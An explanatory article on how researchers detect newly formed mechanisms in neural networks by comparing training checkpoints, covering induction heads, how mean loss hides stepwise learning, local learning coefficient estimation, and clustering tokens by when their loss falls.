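# Detecting New Mechanisms in Neural Networks by Comparing Training Checkpoints

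## What counts as new structure, and why can the loss curve miss it?

Researchers compare training checkpoints to find out when a neural network acquired a new way of computing something. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each intended to reduce the network's error on a batch of examples. Researchers usually save a copy of the weights periodically during training. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete network that they can run, test and analyze. Nobody designs the computation that training produces, so a series of checkpoints is the closest thing to a record of how it developed.

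Most of this work concerns language models, which predict text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At every position, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results turns them into probabilities. The per-token loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. This loss is measured in nats, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of about 0.69 nats, and 5% gives about 3 nats. The loss curve plots the mean of these losses over many tokens against the training step.

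Activations are the values that the network computes from a given input text on the way to the logits. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each position in the text has a vector called the residual stream, which each layer adds to. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions, and multi-layer perceptrons transform the information already at a position.

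### Behaviour, information and use

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use "mechanism" to mean the organisation of activations, and of the operations on them, that produces a particular behaviour. New structure is then a mechanism that a later checkpoint has and an earlier one lacks. A transition is the limited stretch of training in which that mechanism forms or replaces another.

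It is hard to decide what counts as new structure because behaviour, information and use can change separately between two checkpoints. Behaviour is what the network outputs for given inputs, and researchers measure it by running the network. Information is what an observer could work out from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Researchers measure it by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen property from the activations. Use is the computation through which that information affects the output. To measure it, researchers have to intervene by erasing or swapping some activations and checking whether the output changes.

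Probes and interventions can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the image patches showing the objects, yet swapping those activations for others did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the swap changed predictions even though probes recovered little about the count. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reports a similar case in a transformer trained on a task that an explicit formula solves. Intermediate quantities of the formula were linearly decodable at a certain digit position, but the output relied on other information from that position. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat the step from "represented" to "used" as one that needs its own evidence. They add that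 a successful intervention shows only that a component matters, not what it does.

The computation can also change while the behaviour stays the same. According to Barez and colleagues, different components can take over an algorithm during training while the algorithm persists. So a change in behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in mechanism. This is a problem because behaviour is by far the easiest of the three to measure.

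### The induction head

The induction head is the best-studied mechanism whose emergence during training has been dated. It is an attention head that continues a pattern seen earlier in the context, so after A B ... A it predicts B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked it through the training of dozens of transformers. One example in the paper is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "The Dursleys" occurs several times. The models split the name into pieces, and the last piece is "leys".

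An attention head works by matching. Each position issues a query, every position it can attend to offers a key, and the head moves information from the positions whose keys fit the query. An induction circuit needs two such heads, in different layers:

1. When the name first occurs, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from "leys" to the piece just before it, "urs". It writes into the residual stream at "leys" that the preceding token was "urs".
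2. Some sentences later the text reaches "urs" again. The induction head, in a later layer, issues a query for positions whose preceding token was "urs". The key at the old "leys" fits, because of what the previous-token head wrote there.
3. The induction head attends to that position, copies the identity of the token it finds, and so raises the logit of "leys" as the next token.

None of this depends on which tokens A and B are, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by a test on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised facts about language don't help. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token earlier in the sequence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The two-head picture is an idealisation. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that several previous-token heads and several induction heads can cooperate in practice.

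The circuit needs one head to build on the output of another, and the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained never developed it. In the deeper models it formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window the models became much better at using long contexts, as measured by the loss at the 50th token of a passage minus the loss at the 500th, which rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. That window is specific to those training runs. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation in batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size.

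In a minimal model, we can see almost completely how the loss depends on the circuit. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces such a model to 19 effective parameters, three of which grow large during training and together form an induction head. When only these three were allowed to change during training, the loss curve was much the same, with the drop slightly earlier if anything.

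### How averaging hides a transition

Unusually, induction heads left a visible bump on the loss curve. Repetition is common in ordinary text, so the circuit changed predictions on a large share of tokens at once. Olsson and colleagues remark that the arrival of arithmetic, by comparison, would be "microscopic on the loss curve".

Suppose a new mechanism affects 1% of tokens and lowers the loss on each by 2 nats within 100 steps. For those tokens, the probability of the correct token rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4 (for example, from 5% to 37%), but the mean loss over all tokens falls by only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 nats. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens starts with a loss near ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, so on a plot of the whole run this drop covers about one five-hundredth of the vertical axis. The training loss usually also fluctuates from batch to batch because the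 text differs.

With many such events, even the tiny step disappears. If 1,000 mechanisms each lower the loss on a different 0.1% of tokens by 2 nats over 100 steps, and each starts when the previous one finishes, then each token's loss drops abruptly once and is otherwise flat. The mean loss falls by 0.002 nats every 100 steps. If each drop is steady, the loss curve is a straight line that falls 2 nats over 100,000 steps, with no visible steps. If the drops are more frequent early in training and less frequent later, the line becomes the usual loss curve, which is steep at first and then gradually flattens.

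Real training looks a good deal like this. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, recorded the loss of individual held-out tokens at successive checkpoints, and fitted each token's curve with a single smooth step:

ℓᵢ(t) ≈ cᵢ + Δᵢ · [1 − σ(λᵢ(t − τᵢ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here cᵢ is the level at which token i ends up, Δᵢ the size of its drop, λᵢ the drop's sharpness and τᵢ the time of its midpoint. Averaging the fitted steps reproduced the smooth measured loss. Wang and colleagues then gave every token the same average drop shape, keeping only the individual times τᵢ, and still reproduced the rate at which the loss falls. The shape of the curve therefore depends mostly on how many tokens drop at each time. They found the same when they varied the amount of data (50 runs) or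 the size of the model (60 runs, up to roughly 6 billion parameters) instead of the training step.

This is good evidence that the mean loss can fall smoothly even if the loss on every token falls in steps. It is weaker evidence about mechanisms, because the fit gives each token one main step even where the decline is slow and λᵢ is small, and because a simultaneous drop in loss on a thousand tokens may come from one new circuit or several.

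Average accuracy can miss changes in the same way. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), one model improved on 164 puzzle families, got worse on one and stayed at zero on 11. Some families jumped from failure to high accuracy between checkpoints, but the aggregate curve did not show these jumps.

A new mechanism can also raise the loss on some tokens while lowering it on others, and if these changes cancel, the mean loss stays the same. In the Harry Potter passage, the first "Mrs Potter" comes after two instances of "Mrs Dursley". When induction heads form, the model starts to predict "Dursley" there too, so the loss on "Potter" goes up while the loss on "leys" goes down.

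Splitting up the average loss still misses structure that forms before it affects any token's loss. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten algorithmic tasks. On binary addition, the loss barely changed for a long stretch and then dropped sharply. Probes could already read the carry bit at early digit positions during the flat stretch. Erasing the carry from the activations lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points on 16-bit sums and 75 on 64-bit sums, while erasing another decodable quantity, a bit of the first operand, did not lower accuracy on 16-bit sums. Accuracy can fall by 75 points only if the network can already add, so the erasure shows that the finished network uses the carry. It remains open whether anything used the carry while the loss was still flat.

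### What to compare, and with what in mind

Two checkpoints can be compared by their losses, outputs, activations or weights. Losses are the easiest to compare because there is one number per token, in the same units at every checkpoint. But the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so two checkpoints can have the same loss and still spread the remaining probability quite differently. Comparing the full outputs shows this difference. Activations show what happens inside the network, but they are hard to match between checkpoints. Barez and colleagues explain that the same feature may lie along a different direction at a later checkpoint, and that a probe trained on one checkpoint degrades on another. Weights are the most complete record and the hardest to interpret, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Weight-based measures include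 the local learning coefficient from singular learning theory, which measures how fast the volume of nearly equally good weights shrinks around a checkpoint.

A model's activations can keep changing after its accuracy levels off. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks grammar accuracy and the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints. In the language model Pythia-1B, both change markedly between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, and accuracy on one grammar test rises from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90%. In another model, OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levels off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations keep changing up to 3 trillion. This late change might be new structure or drift, and the similarity score alone is not enough to tell which.

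Methods also differ in how much a researcher must know beforehand. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) calls a method top-down if it measures a predefined skill at each checkpoint and looks for sudden changes. The prefix-matching test for induction heads is an example. Bottom-up methods start without a hypothesis and group data by how its loss behaves during training. The paper's own method, POLCA, divides each token's loss change among directions in weight space before grouping the data.

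Top-down tests rely on a prior understanding of how the network performs the task, and the abstract of *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* describes such methods as the most reliable. That understanding isn't available for a mechanism nobody has described yet. Bottom-up methods can at least show when in training a change occurred and which tokens to examine, but the change still has to be explained afterwards. A bump on the loss curve also needs explaining, because a batch of gibberish can raise the loss and so can the development of in-context learning, as *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* points out.

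### Sensitivity, false alarms and timing error

A method's sensitivity is the share of real transitions it flags. It depends on how many tokens a transition affects, how much their loss changes, and how close the next transition is. *Tracking Training Phases* compared 53 measures and found that all of them recovered transitions less well once the transitions overlapped. Measuring sensitivity requires a training run whose transitions are already known from another source, and such runs are scarce outside small artificial tasks.

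A false alarm is a flag at a point in training where no mechanism formed or replaced another. A scheduled change in learning rate or the choice of metric can cause one. Suppose a test counts a ten-token answer as correct only if every token is right. As the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The score rises sharply even if nothing inside the network changed suddenly.

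Timing error is the flagged time minus the time at which the mechanism formed, so it is negative if the flag comes early. Both times need a convention. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough by its start, the step t at which a curve f accelerates most, where [f(t+Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−Δ)] is largest. To find the start of a falling loss, f has to be the loss with its sign reversed. Every curve has such a maximum, so finding one does not establish that a transition occurred. Wang and colleagues date by the middle of the drop. For a drop of their shape that takes 100 training steps to go from 10% to 90% complete, the two conventions differ by 30 steps.

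The spacing of checkpoints usually matters more. If a developer saves the weights every 1,000 steps, a comparison can show only which two checkpoints a 100-step transition fell between. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for each of their large models, and they acknowledge that this weakens their result, because two events are much more likely to fall in the same interval by chance when there are 15 intervals than when there are hundreds.

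## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and how is it estimated?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a single number that depends on the shape of the loss around a checkpoint's weights. It is a bottom-up measure, so researchers need no hypothesis to estimate it. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weights produce the same outputs.

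### Volume around a minimum

Suppose that the weights w* are at a local minimum of the loss, so that no small change lowers it. Some small changes raise the loss and others make no difference. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around w* in which the loss is at most ε above its value at w*. The region shrinks as ε does, and the LLC, written λ, is the exponent that sets how fast. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by the form that the volume takes for very small ε:

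V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that equals 1 in the examples below. When m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify weights that meet the stricter tolerance. A low LLC means that the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss much, a property called degeneracy.

With a single weight and the loss w², the region is |w| ≤ √ε. Its length is 2ε^(1/2), so the exponent is 1/2. For the loss w⁴ the length is 2ε^(1/4) and the exponent 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, give examples with three weights:

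- For w₁² + w₂² + w₃², the region is a ball of radius √ε. Its volume is (4/3)π · ε^(3/2), so the LLC is 3/2.
- For w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, substitute w₁ = ε^(1/2)u₁, w₂ = ε^(1/4)u₂ and w₃ = ε^(1/4)u₃. The region becomes u₁² + u₂⁴ + u₃⁴ ≤ 1, which has a fixed volume, and the substitution multiplies that volume by ε^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4) = ε. The LLC is 1.

Halving the tolerance therefore divides the volume by about 2.8 in the first case and by 2 in the second. The loss w₁² + w₂², which doesn't depend on w₃, also has an LLC of 1, so quite different loss shapes can have the same LLC. A change in the LLC doesn't identify which weights became more or less important.

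The LLC also does not depend on how steeply the loss curves. Replacing w₁² with 100w₁² makes the region ten times narrower in that direction at every ε, which changes c but not the exponent. If the loss is quadratic in all d weights, the LLC is d/2 regardless of steepness. Degeneracy lowers it below d/2, so people sometimes interpret the LLC as half an effective number of parameters.

*Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that a researcher has to choose the neighbourhood's radius, and that the lowest LLC of any point within that radius sets the exponent for the whole neighbourhood.

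Bayesian inference gives a theoretical reason to expect the LLC to change when a mechanism forms. With n data points, most of the probability ends up in the region of weight space with the lowest free energy, which is roughly n · loss + λ · ln n, where λ is the LLC. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 nats lower than another but an LLC higher by 10. Its free energy becomes lower once 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n, at about 9,100 data points. Until then the simpler, less accurate region is favoured, and afterwards the probability moves quite suddenly to the more accurate one.

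Training by gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues write that the general connection between the two is not yet understood. They cite earlier experiments on small autoencoders in which both processes jumped between solutions and the estimated LLC jumped too. The free-energy argument best fits transitions in which the LLC rises, but in real training it sometimes falls.

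### Estimating it by shaking the weights

Nobody can measure a volume directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near the checkpoint and look at how much worse they are:

λ̂ = nβ · (mean loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

The probability of sampling weights w is proportional to exp(−nβ · loss(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). Lowering the inverse temperature β makes weights with higher loss more likely to be sampled. The localisation strength γ keeps the samples near the checkpoint w*.

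We can see why this recovers the LLC by ignoring γ and setting m to 1. The volume with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), the derivative of ε^λ. Sampling weights this volume by e^(−nβε). The excess loss of the samples therefore follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ.

The samples come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. Each chain of samples starts at the checkpoint. At each step, the sampler takes a random batch of data and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. It also pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint, in proportion to γ and to their distance from it, and adds Gaussian noise. The estimator averages the batch losses over all steps and chains. Each step takes about as much compute as a step of training.

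Localisation is needed because a chain with too small a γ can escape to a better minimum. The mean sampled loss may then be lower than the checkpoint's, and the estimate comes out negative. A large γ has a less obvious effect. For a single weight with loss (h/2)w², where h is the curvature, the estimator returns

(1/2) · nβh / (nβh + γ)

instead of the true 1/2. If h is well below γ/(nβ), the weight hardly counts. So the estimate does depend on curvature, although the LLC itself does not.

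Hoogland and colleagues chose the sampling settings by trying a range of them and plotting the running estimate along each chain. The steps should be large enough for the estimate to level off before the chain ends, but small enough that it doesn't explode. Settings that work at the end of training can fail on earlier checkpoints, so they checked some of those separately. For their language model, they ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, which took about 200 GPU hours in total. In theory, β should be 1/ln n, but with a large dataset this requires tiny steps. They instead replaced n with the batch size of 100, giving nβ = 100/ln 100, or about 21.7. They also reused the same random noise and batches at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother.

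### Checks against known answers

Researchers know the exact LLC for very few networks, mainly deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn with no nonlinearity between them. Lau and colleagues found their estimates accurate in such networks with up to 100 million weights. They had no true values for ResNet18, an image classifier, and consider the estimates useful only for comparing models that differ in one respect.

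In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) ran a harder test by constructing weights whose LLC they could compute exactly. The earlier comparison used the lowest LLC that each linear network could have, which is only a lower bound at randomly generated weights. Plain SGLD had an average error near zero at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of its runs diverged at those step sizes. A variant with RMSProp preconditioning, which adapts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly. Plain SGLD's estimates were too low at the most degenerate points, while the RMSProp variant's were too high at less degenerate ones.

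They then tried the samplers on attention heads in a four-layer language model. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp variant failed visibly, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers. No theorem rules out such errors, because existing proofs that SGLD converges assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, and even deep linear networks exceed that limit.

The absolute size of an LLC estimate for a language model therefore means little. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated the LLC of the same trained model while changing only the localisation and step size, and the results varied by orders of magnitude. Comparisons need identical sampler settings and the same loss function. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proposes comparing agents from different training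 set-ups by estimating all their LLCs on one fixed loss.

### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues have made the most detailed use so far of the LLC to identify when a language model changes during training. They trained a small transformer on a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The model had two layers of attention heads, no multi-layer perceptrons and about 3 million weights. They plotted the estimated LLC against the training step and looked for plateaus, where it briefly stops changing. The idea is that the network settles near one kind of solution before moving to the next. Four plateaus divided the run into five stages, which ended at 900, 6,500, 8,500, 17,000 and 50,000 steps. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and attention that matched these stages.

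By about step 900, the model had learned bigrams (which token tends to follow which). Its predictions were closest to the bigram frequencies in the training data around that boundary, with a cross-entropy only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value.

Between steps 900 and 6,500, the model began to use token positions. Hoogland and colleagues tested this by setting the positional embedding, the part of the input that encodes position, to zero. This made almost no difference to the loss before step 900, but increased the loss afterwards. The model also got much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens.

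In the third stage, between steps 6,500 and 8,500, the estimated LLC fell, which suggests that the model became simpler. Yet during this stage two first-layer heads started turning into previous-token heads, the first half of the induction circuit. A new mechanism therefore does not always come with a rise in the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be responsible for the fall, but they have no worked-out explanation.

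Between steps 8,500 and 17,000, two second-layer heads became induction heads. Their prefix-matching scores rose, and the model became better at using long contexts. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the remaining 33,000 steps.

This model's loss curve does not clearly show the boundaries between stages. When Hoogland and colleagues trained five models with different starting weights and batch orders, the first four stages appeared in all of them, so chance in the sampling is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The pattern could still be specific to the architecture and dataset, which all five runs shared.

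They did the same with a model of about 50,000 weights that is given pairs of numbers (x, y) from a noisy linear rule and must predict the next y. By step 1,000 it had learned the best prediction that ignores the examples, and by step 40,000 it could infer the rule from them. In the next two stages, which ended at steps 126,000 and 320,000, the estimated LLC fell substantially and the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero, so the output no longer depended on many other weights. This plausibly explains the lower LLC, and the structural change would be easy to miss in the loss. The fifth stage again showed nothing significant. Two standard measures of curvature, the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, did not reveal three of the four boundaries between stages in this model.

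### How firm are the boundaries?

In theory the LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is almost never at one. The loss can usually still fall in some direction, and we might expect a sampler to move that way. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates with strong enough localisation, but they say that why this works is an open problem. They speculate that the estimates may describe a different landscape, in which the current weights are at a critical point. Until someone settles this, the LLC curve of a training run is an empirical signal motivated by theory.

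The plateaus also depend on the method used to find them. Hoogland and colleagues smooth the curve and compute its slope against the logarithm of the training step. Where the curve switches between rising and falling, as it does on either side of the third stage, the slope passes through zero and the boundary is fairly clear. Elsewhere the curve may only flatten out, and it counts as a plateau if the slope has a local minimum below a chosen tolerance. More smoothing, a lower tolerance or a different axis can remove such a boundary. The axis matters because the slope against ln t is t times the slope against t. Multiplying by t doesn't move an exact zero, but it makes a gentle slope late in training look much steeper. In three of the five runs, the same procedure split the fifth stage further, but the estimates are noisy there and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusion from the split.

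A more serious problem for dating mechanisms is that a mechanism can start forming well before its stage begins. The heads that would form the induction circuit started to compose early in the second stage, thousands of steps before the fourth stage began at step 8,500 and before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. A later head composes with an earlier one when it reads from directions in the residual stream that the earlier head writes to, which can be measured from the weights alone. Dating the circuit by the start of the fourth stage gives the time it began to work, which may be what a researcher wants, but misses most of its assembly.

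The second stage contains at least three developments (the use of position, common sequences and this early composition) with no plateau between them. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes to have their own stage. The LLC of the whole network is one number, so it can obscure separate changes, much as the mean loss does.

### One head, or one kind of text

A partial remedy is to estimate the LLC for part of the network, or on part of the data. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) do both on the same two-layer architecture in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. For the weight-refined LLC, they let SGLD move only the weights of one attention head. For the data-refined LLC, they compute the loss on a different set of texts, such as computer code, without changing the checkpoint. Combining the two gives one curve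 for each head on each kind of text.

The curves for different heads look similar at first and then separate. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, sorted the heads into the same groups as a classification by their behaviour at the end of training: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and "multigram" heads, which help predict common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent. In the second layer, the heads with higher values had mostly memorised more multigrams, while those with lower values followed simple rules such as induction or matching brackets. This agreement with behaviour is better evidence that the LLC tracks mechanisms than the stage boundaries are, because the behavioural labels do not use the LLC.

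By the end of training, the model's two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a significantly higher LLC on code. If that head specialises in code, removing it should most harm the model's predictions of patterns common in code. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues tested this by removing each head in turn and looking at the tokens whose loss rose most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, these tokens more often involved punctuation and syntax.

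Wang, Hoogland and colleagues also measured the LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which can represent only simple multigrams. Around the third stage, the heads' LLC on this text began to diverge from their LLC on ordinary text. It fell in the first-layer multigram heads and rose for a time in the second layer. This divergence led them to a previously unknown circuit, in which heads in both layers cooperate on more complex multigrams. The refined LLC helped them find where to look, but they needed other interpretability techniques to support their explanation.

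The estimator's problems remain. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues have "reason to believe" that the estimates put the heads in the correct order, but they do not vouch for the values themselves. Someone also has to choose the heads and the texts, so the method loses some of the original advantage of needing no hypothesis.

### Larger models

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) studied the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights and includes the largest language models in this line of work. They compared the estimated LLC at successive checkpoints with how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5 nats. In theory, a model with a higher LLC needs finer rounding, because the region of good weights around it is smaller. The relation was close to linear over a large range of checkpoints, with an R² of 0.98.

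This check is independent because rounding involves no SGLD. However, it is weaker than it seems from the 0.98, because both quantities rise during training and any two steadily rising curves correlate well.

The settings also limit what the estimates can mean. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30, so even if the sampled weights were 10 nats worse than the checkpoint, which is nearly the gap between perfect prediction and random guessing, the estimate would be only 300. The estimator therefore cannot produce the true value if it is in the thousands or millions. For comparison, a model with 6.9 billion weights and no degeneracy would have an LLC of 3.45 billion. They also set the step size separately for different model sizes, which makes comparing small and large models risky. They list the gaps in the theory of SGLD and the poorly understood effect of temperature among the "serious problems"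 with current practice.

In every Pythia model above 70 million weights, the LLC rose smoothly with the training step, without the turns that marked the third stage in the small model. The measurements may have started too late to show such turns. Urdshals and colleagues used step 2,000 as their first checkpoint, and at about 2 million tokens per step, the models had already seen some 4 billion tokens. *Crosscoding Through Time* recorded marked changes in Pythia-1B's grammar accuracy and activations before that point. It is also possible that larger models acquire so many mechanisms at once that the LLC of the whole network averages them out, as the mean loss does. Estimates at earlier checkpoints, or for single heads, could help to separate these explanations.

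## Can tokens be grouped by when their loss falls?

The LLC of a whole network, like the mean loss, is a single number that can hide separate changes. Researchers can avoid this by tracking each token's loss separately. If a new mechanism improves the predictions of certain tokens, their losses should fall at about the same time. Grouping tokens by when their losses fall may therefore identify the tokens that a mechanism affects, even before anyone knows what the mechanism does.

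### The loss matrix

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of text that is not in the training data, so that memorising it cannot lower the loss.
2. Run every checkpoint on this text and record the loss on each token. The result is a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each checkpoint.
3. Decide what to compare. Kangaslahti and colleagues list three options: the loss itself, its change since the previous checkpoint, and the absolute size of that change.
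4. Choose a distance between rows. The most common is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences.
5. Run a clustering algorithm. With k-means, the researcher fixes the number of groups, and each row goes to the group with the nearest mean. HDBSCAN looks for dense regions of similar rows and leaves isolated rows out as outliers.
6. Read the tokens nearest the centre of each cluster, with their contexts, and look for what they have in common.

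The clustering settings limit what the procedure can find. In an arithmetic experiment with 5,000 tokens, Kangaslahti and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to 150, so a skill that affects fewer than 3% of the tokens could not have its own cluster. They picked the settings that worked best on this task, where they knew the skills, but settings for unlabelled text can't be chosen this way.

The columns need not be evenly spaced. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) saved 222 checkpoints in each run of a million steps, with gaps that grew from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end. This spacing suits losses that change fastest early on, but it makes the timing of late falls less precise.

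### Six tokens at five checkpoints

A small invented example shows how much depends on the third step.

| Token | Loss at checkpoints 1 to 5 (nats) | Change between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 0, −4, 0, 0 |
| B | 9, 9, 5, 5, 5 | 0, −4, 0, 0 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 0, 0, 0, −4 |
| D | 9, 9, 9, 9, 5 | 0, 0, 0, −4 |
| E | 9, 9, 5, 5, 1 | 0, −4, 0, −4 |
| F | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 0, −1, 0, 0 |

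The losses on A and B fall at the same time, but B is harder to predict. Their raw losses differ by 4 at all five checkpoints, so the distance between them is √(5 × 16), or 8.9. A and C differ by 4 at only two checkpoints, so their distance is √(2 × 16), or 5.7. Grouping by raw loss therefore pairs A with C and B with D, according to how hard the tokens are. We want to group tokens by when their loss falls, and using the changes in loss does this. It pairs A with B and C with D, with a distance of zero within each pair.

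Changes are noisier than raw losses, because each one combines the noise of two checkpoints. They also don't reflect how far apart in time two falls are. If C's loss fell one interval after A's instead of two, their changes would still be 5.7 apart, while the distance between their raw losses would shrink to 4. Subtracting each token's final loss from its row is a compromise. A and B then become identical, and the distance between two tokens still grows with the time between their falls.

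F's loss falls when A's and B's do, but only by 1 nat, so its changes are closer to those of a token whose loss never moves (a distance of 1) than to A's and B's (a distance of 3). Rescaling all rows to the same length makes F identical to A and B, but it also magnifies the noise in rows where nothing happened. Using absolute changes would also group A with tokens whose loss rises when A's falls. That can be useful, since one mechanism can lower the loss on some tokens and raise it on others, as induction heads do with "leys" and "Potter".

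E is the hardest token to group. Its loss fell once with each pair, so its changes are at a distance of exactly 4 from both. A method that assigns each token to only one group can't group E correctly.

### A test with known skills

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, tried loss-based clustering on puzzles with five known skills. Each puzzle defines a chain of variables, such as r = 1, y = not r and b = not y, lists the definitions in scrambled order, and asks for the value of one variable. That variable's position in the chain determines the skill. In this example b is third, so the model has to work out y first.

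They trained a model 10 times, each time with a different random mixture of the skills, and recorded its loss on 500 test puzzles at 120 checkpoints per run. This gave 1,200 losses for each puzzle. Clustering the puzzles by these losses, using k-means with five groups, recovered the correct skill for 61.0% of them. Random grouping would give roughly 20%. They also clustered the puzzles by their embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent text. The best embeddings, from the trained model itself, gave 38.4%, and the others gave about 25%.

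So the timing of learning contained information about the skills that was not easy to get from the embeddings. Still, 39% of the puzzles ended up in the wrong group, even though the researchers had supplied the correct number of groups. The ten runs probably helped a lot, because a model that sees few examples of a skill should learn it later. Two skills learned at the same time in one run can therefore be learned at different times in another run with a different mix of examples. Developers of large models rarely have ten runs to compare.

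Results from single runs are weaker. When Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered raw losses from one run, they missed the skill of carrying digits when adding. On English text, they found only one fairly simple skill, continuing a noun that spans several tokens.

### Tokens that depend on several skills

Token E has many counterparts in real text. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn discrete units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. In their model, a network learns the most frequently useful units first. The k-th unit helps with a fraction pₖ of tokens, proportional to k^−(α+1), and lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a. After n units, the loss that remains to be removed is

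(b − a) · (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + ...) ∝ n^−α

This is a smooth power law, although every unit arrives in a single jump.

The derivation assumes that each token depends on at most one unit. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene. They call tokens that depend on several units polygenic. They compared the losses of individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. Some losses fell abruptly at one size, but most fell at several. So most tokens may be polygenic, or learning may not be discrete. Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. They had only one run per model size, so some of the abrupt falls could be noise.

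To find the units, Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by gradient instead of by when their loss fell. The gradient of a token's loss measures how the loss would change with a small change in each weight. If a network uses the same internal module to predict two tokens, their gradients should be similar. The researchers computed gradients for 10,000 tokens that a model with 19 million weights predicted almost perfectly. They then measured the angle between each pair of gradients and divided the tokens into 400 clusters.

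Many clusters were coherent. One, for example, contained different numbers that each continued a sequence. In most clusters, however, the predicted token was always the same, so the gradients may partly reflect the output and not how the network arrived at it. Michaud and colleagues had also removed tokens that the model could predict by induction, partly because the method had failed to group them together in early tests. This failure is worrying because induction is the mechanism we understand best. The method also assumes that every token is monogenic. It uses only one checkpoint, so a researcher would still have to plot each cluster's loss over training to see when it fell.

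*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for treating skills as independent contributions that add up, and notes that the units found often do not match interpretable skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) extends the model to skills that build on one another.

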